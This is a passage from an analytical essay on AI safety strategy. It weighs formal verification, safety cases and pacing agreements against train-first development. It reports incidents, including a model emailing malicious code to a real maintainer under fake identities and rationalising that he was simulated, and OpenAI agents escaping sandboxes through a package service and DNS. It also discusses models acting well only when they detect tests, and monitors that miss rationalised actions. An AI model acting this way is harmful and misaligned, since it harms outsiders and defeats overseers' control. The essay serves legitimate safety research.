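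The maintainer never approved the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI discovered the problem because its security team saw data leaving through Tor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). It then reviewed 122 runs with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

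AISI acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Some exercises also had faulty instructions that prohibited the intended route to the solution. In seven of ten runs with these instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route anyway.

### What the investigation could and couldn't explain

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise, and AISI wanted to know whether this was an honest mistake. When a long task no longer fits into a model's working memory, the model writes a summary and continues from it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools so that it couldn't affect anyone.

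After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with 16 additions. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking otherwise. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real projects have one. Another was that the date was 2026, which was the actual year. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument from several models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" because the errors consistently favoured continuing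 with the task. Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

This diagnosis is useful for monitoring. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning made them sound acceptable.

Järviniemi and colleagues didn't establish why Mythos 5 reasons like this. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about the training. They also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and couldn't verify that either reflected what drove its behaviour.

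It is just as hard to tell whether the problem has gone away. AISI tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
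| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. But the newer models also considered that they might be in a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models have better values or are better at spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet.

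A low score can also be less reassuring than it looks. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its main stated reason for stopping was practical obstacles, not that the attack would be wrong. A more capable model with the same reasoning might overcome those obstacles.

### Are people keeping up?

Someone who favours training first can count this as a success. AISI noticed the attack while it was still failing, published a report within about a week, and stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Within months, Anthropic had models that almost never behaved this way in simulated tests. None of this required a theory of intelligence. Telephone exchanges became reliable in much the same way, as engineers fixed the errors that showed up in use.

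The comparison is weak because a bug in a telephone exchange doesn't depend on whether engineers are watching. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, each correction may remove the evidence of a problem without fixing it. The approach also needs failures that people can see and survive, and this failure was found through network traffic, not by understanding the model.

A pessimist would point out that AISI and Anthropic published their explanations on October 23, 87 days after AISI discovered the attack. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 70 percent in that time. By October 23, the investigators were already testing newer models that recognised tests more often. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

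However, the tools for reading activations are improving too, and nobody measures understanding on a scale comparable with time horizons, so we can't say for certain that the gap is widening. There is good evidence that developers can reduce a bad behaviour once they have seen it, but much weaker evidence that they know why it happened or whether it would return outside a test. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on Opus 5.5 would help. If Opus 5.5 still refused to attack after researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, the case for better training would be much stronger.

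## Combining proof with training, and rules that would slow the competition

The argument from verified software is about whether AI built from theory can match trained AI, system for system. Theory could make AI safer even if it can't. Developers could prove correct only the software around a trained model, or let a network discover an algorithm and then prove the algorithm correct. They could also be required to argue that a model is safe before going any further, or they could agree with their rivals to slow down.

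### Proving the software around a model

A developer can leave a trained model unchanged and prove properties of the programs that confine it, control its access to files and encrypt its traffic. Amazon has already done something similar for virtual machines with its Nitro Isolation Engine. Premise 4, that the obstacles to proof are at least as strong for AI, does not hold for this approach because these programs are ordinary software that can stay small and seldom change.

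The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out through a gap of this kind. OpenAI had blocked their environment from the internet, but they could still write files to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the agents used Artifactory to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. In September another agent sent a question to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up website addresses.

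Both escapes broke a rule that anyone could have written in advance: nothing inside the environment can send data to a machine outside it. But a proof about the sandbox program alone would not have ruled out either escape. The proof would also have had to cover the package service, the DNS settings and anything else the agents could reach.

A proof that the model was isolated would not have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from emailing malicious code to a stranger, because the UK AI Security Institute had given it internet access. Useful models often need such access. When OpenAI's staff start using a new model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's own behaviour, 日本時事新聞 reports. Proofs of isolation therefore protect people more during training than when the model is doing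 its most valuable work.

These proofs could take a manageable amount of work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates the effort by scaling it with the square of a program's length. Its reference is seL4, which has 10,000 lines and took 20 person-years to verify, so a program of *n* lines would need 20 × (*n*/10,000)² person-years. The table applies this formula to two programs that keep virtual machines apart and to the whole Linux kernel.

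| Program | Lines of code | Person-years without AI | If AI makes proof 10 times faster | If AI makes proof 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| KVM | 150,000 | 4,500 | 450 | 45 |
| Linux | 40 million | 320 million | 32 million | 3.2 million |

The article predicted that AI would speed up such work by 3 to 10 times over the next few years. The xv6 proof has since taken roughly 1/35 of the human effort that seL4's did, though xv6 is a slightly smaller kernel. At that rate, Firecracker would take about 14 person-years, which a large AI developer could easily afford. But the formula is based on very little data and leaves out the work of writing specifications.

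Verified code can also go unused. Researchers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure connections, but few people adopted it, partly because applications written for its main competitor would need rewriting to use it. This should be less of a problem for an AI developer, which controls its own sandbox.

### Turning what a network has learned into proved code

In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk, Tegmark proposes never deploying the most powerful networks. As in his 2023 paper with Omohundro, AI would extract code from them, and only proved code would be deployed. He calls this *vericoding*, in which AI writes both the program and the proof from a person's specification. If a scientist worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, he says, we would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the scientist on board to steer.

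This fits premise 1 very well, because the finished AI would be verified software. It rejects premise 4 on the grounds that AI can now do the laborious work.

In the 2025 benchmark that Tegmark reports, AI succeeded at vericoding on 27 percent of tasks in Lean, 44 percent in Rust and 82 percent in Dafny. Much of the gap probably comes from the tools, since Dafny passes much of the proof to an automatic solver. AI did better when it only had to prove that existing code met its specification, and its success rate on that task rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

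In 2026, AI wrote proofs on a larger scale, including proofs of a small operating system and of code for the messaging app Signal. But one system that year, ProofCoder, solved only 60 percent of a different set of software proofs. More importantly, all these projects started with a specification. They test whether AI can write proved code that meets a given specification, and provide little evidence about whether it can extract what a large network has learned.

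Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that such software could replace generally capable AI. He doesn't expect explicit programs to beat machine learning at what it does best. If he is right, developers would keep using neural networks for those tasks, and somebody would still have to make the networks safe.

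For example, nobody can write down what makes a translation correct, so we have no specification to prove the extracted program against. We could instead prove that the program always gives the same answer as the network, but then it would have all of the network's faults, including any that nobody has found.

Tegmark's best reply is his conjecture that the fraction of knowledge a mind can turn into code keeps growing with intelligence. Cats can't turn any of their knowledge into code, and people can turn a modest fraction. The conjecture is plausible, and AI's progress in programming fits it, but the amount of knowledge that can't be turned into code could grow too. Suppose a network has 100 useful skills and can turn 20 of them into code, which leaves 80. If a later network has 1,000 skills and can turn 600 into code, the fraction has tripled, but the number left has grown to 400. A competitor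 willing to deploy the network itself gets those 400 skills too.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that tools become agents. Suppose a verified program answers questions about which command a robot should carry out next. Someone can write a short loop that requests a command from the program, sends it to the robot, reports the result and repeats. The program still only answers questions, but the program and loop together form an agent, and the proof about the program's answers may not cover what the agent does over a thousand steps.

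This is a serious problem for a tool that can plan toward any goal, but much less so for a narrow one. If we put a loop around a program that steers a rocket, we get an autopilot. Where engineers can specify which outcomes are acceptable, they could also verify the loop by checking each command before the robot carries it out, as in the guaranteed safe AI proposals. To stop other people from adding unchecked loops, Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on their global standard for hardware that won't run unproved code, so their proposal also requires premise 5 to be false.

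The network can do harm even if it is never deployed. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

### Arguing that a model is safe before going further

Other dangerous industries often ask for something less than a proof. A *safety case*, as defined by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into four parts. Here is how they might look for the claim that a model in training can't reach the internet, using measures that OpenAI has described:

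- **Objective:** no model in training connects to the internet.
- **Argument:** a model would have to get through a sandbox, then a virtual machine, then a boundary around the whole network.
- **Evidence:** OpenAI has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out.
- **Scope:** the research environment only, so the case lapses when staff start using the model for ordinary work.

Three barriers protect much less if a single mistake in the settings can open all of them. A proof would have to establish that the barriers don't share a weakness, or state this as an assumption, but a safety case can just present the best available evidence and leave the reader to judge it. That evidence also goes out of date, because we can't learn much about a stronger model from tests by today's strongest ones.

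As models improve, the argument for their safety has to change. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that developers of weaker models can argue that the model isn't capable of catastrophic harm. Developers of much more dangerous models have to argue that the safeguards would hold or that the model wouldn't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. The last argument is the hardest to support, because investigators still struggle to tell a well-behaved model from one that has recognised a test.

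OpenAI moved toward safety cases after the Hugging Face break-in. In August, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. One reason was early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

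OpenAI paused again after the DNS leak in September, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Its monitors had flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. The company can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such frontier training run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, requires a model to pass a safety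 review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

Safety cases challenge premise 1 because they require developers to justify what they build without requiring a theory or a proof. A developer can write a safety case for a trained network, so the cost of verified software is a poor guide to the cost of a safety case. The evidence can still include proofs, for example about the sandbox.

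A requirement to make the case would also weaken premise 5, but only if someone could enforce it against every developer. OpenAI largely judges its own case. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

OpenAI has accepted extra computing for monitoring, which it estimates at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models need to run. Jan Leike thought an alignment tax half that size might be prohibitive, but he was thinking of customers who could switch suppliers, and much of this monitoring takes place during training and testing. The two pauses, however, lasted only about 25 days in total, and a theory of safe AI would probably take years to develop.

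### Agreeing to slow down

MIRI now puts most of its effort into getting every developer more time, which would make premise 5 false. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

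The heads of the two leading companies also say they want to slow down, though by much less. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, reads this as a fancy way of having no limits.

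In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down a little. If six more generations of models separate us from the most dangerous systems, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the 14-day waits would add 84 days.

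One objection to any such agreement is that rivals wouldn't comply. How serious this is depends on what the rivals want. Suppose two developers each choose whether to wait or race. The table shows how much the first developer values each outcome.

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

If the rival waits with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1, so waiting is better if *p* is more than one half. A developer with these values races only out of fear that the rival will, and anything that makes the rival's promise more believable could persuade it to wait. But if racing while the rival waits is worth 4 instead of 2, racing is worth 3*p* + 1 on average, which is always more than 3*p*. The developer would then race even if it trusted the rival to wait, so an agreement needs penalties.

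Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that safety guarantees can support coordination even between parties that distrust each other, because each can audit the other's guarantees independently. For example, a government could run a foreign company's proof through its own checker instead of taking the company's test results on faith. Ammann adds that developers could reuse a world model and a specification for many AI systems, which would spread the cost and give them less reason to cheat.

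The idea is sound, but it depends on developers having guarantees to exchange. They could soon prove to each other that their sandboxes work, but they can't prove that a general-purpose model is safe, because nobody can state the theorem they would have to prove. A proof about one system also can't show that its owner isn't training another in secret.

Governments would need evidence other than proofs to catch secret training. Inspectors could try to track the specialised chips that training requires and the data centres that hold them. This gets harder if better algorithms let people train equally dangerous models with fewer chips. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's proposals for legislation include outside evaluators who work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could notice a hidden project that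 no proof would reveal, but they could work inside a foreign rival only if it let them in.

Voluntary promises haven't yet shown whether rivals would comply with anything that required real sacrifice. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the leading companies had signed a joint letter about pacing frontier AI development, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

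A halt would hurt theorists too, because the AI that writes their proofs comes from train-first development and would stop improving. But they could keep using existing models, which can prove a small operating system correct, so a halt of a few years would help them much more now than it would have in 2017, when people had to write most long proofs by hand. They would still have to find the right concepts and specifications, and nobody knows how long that would take.
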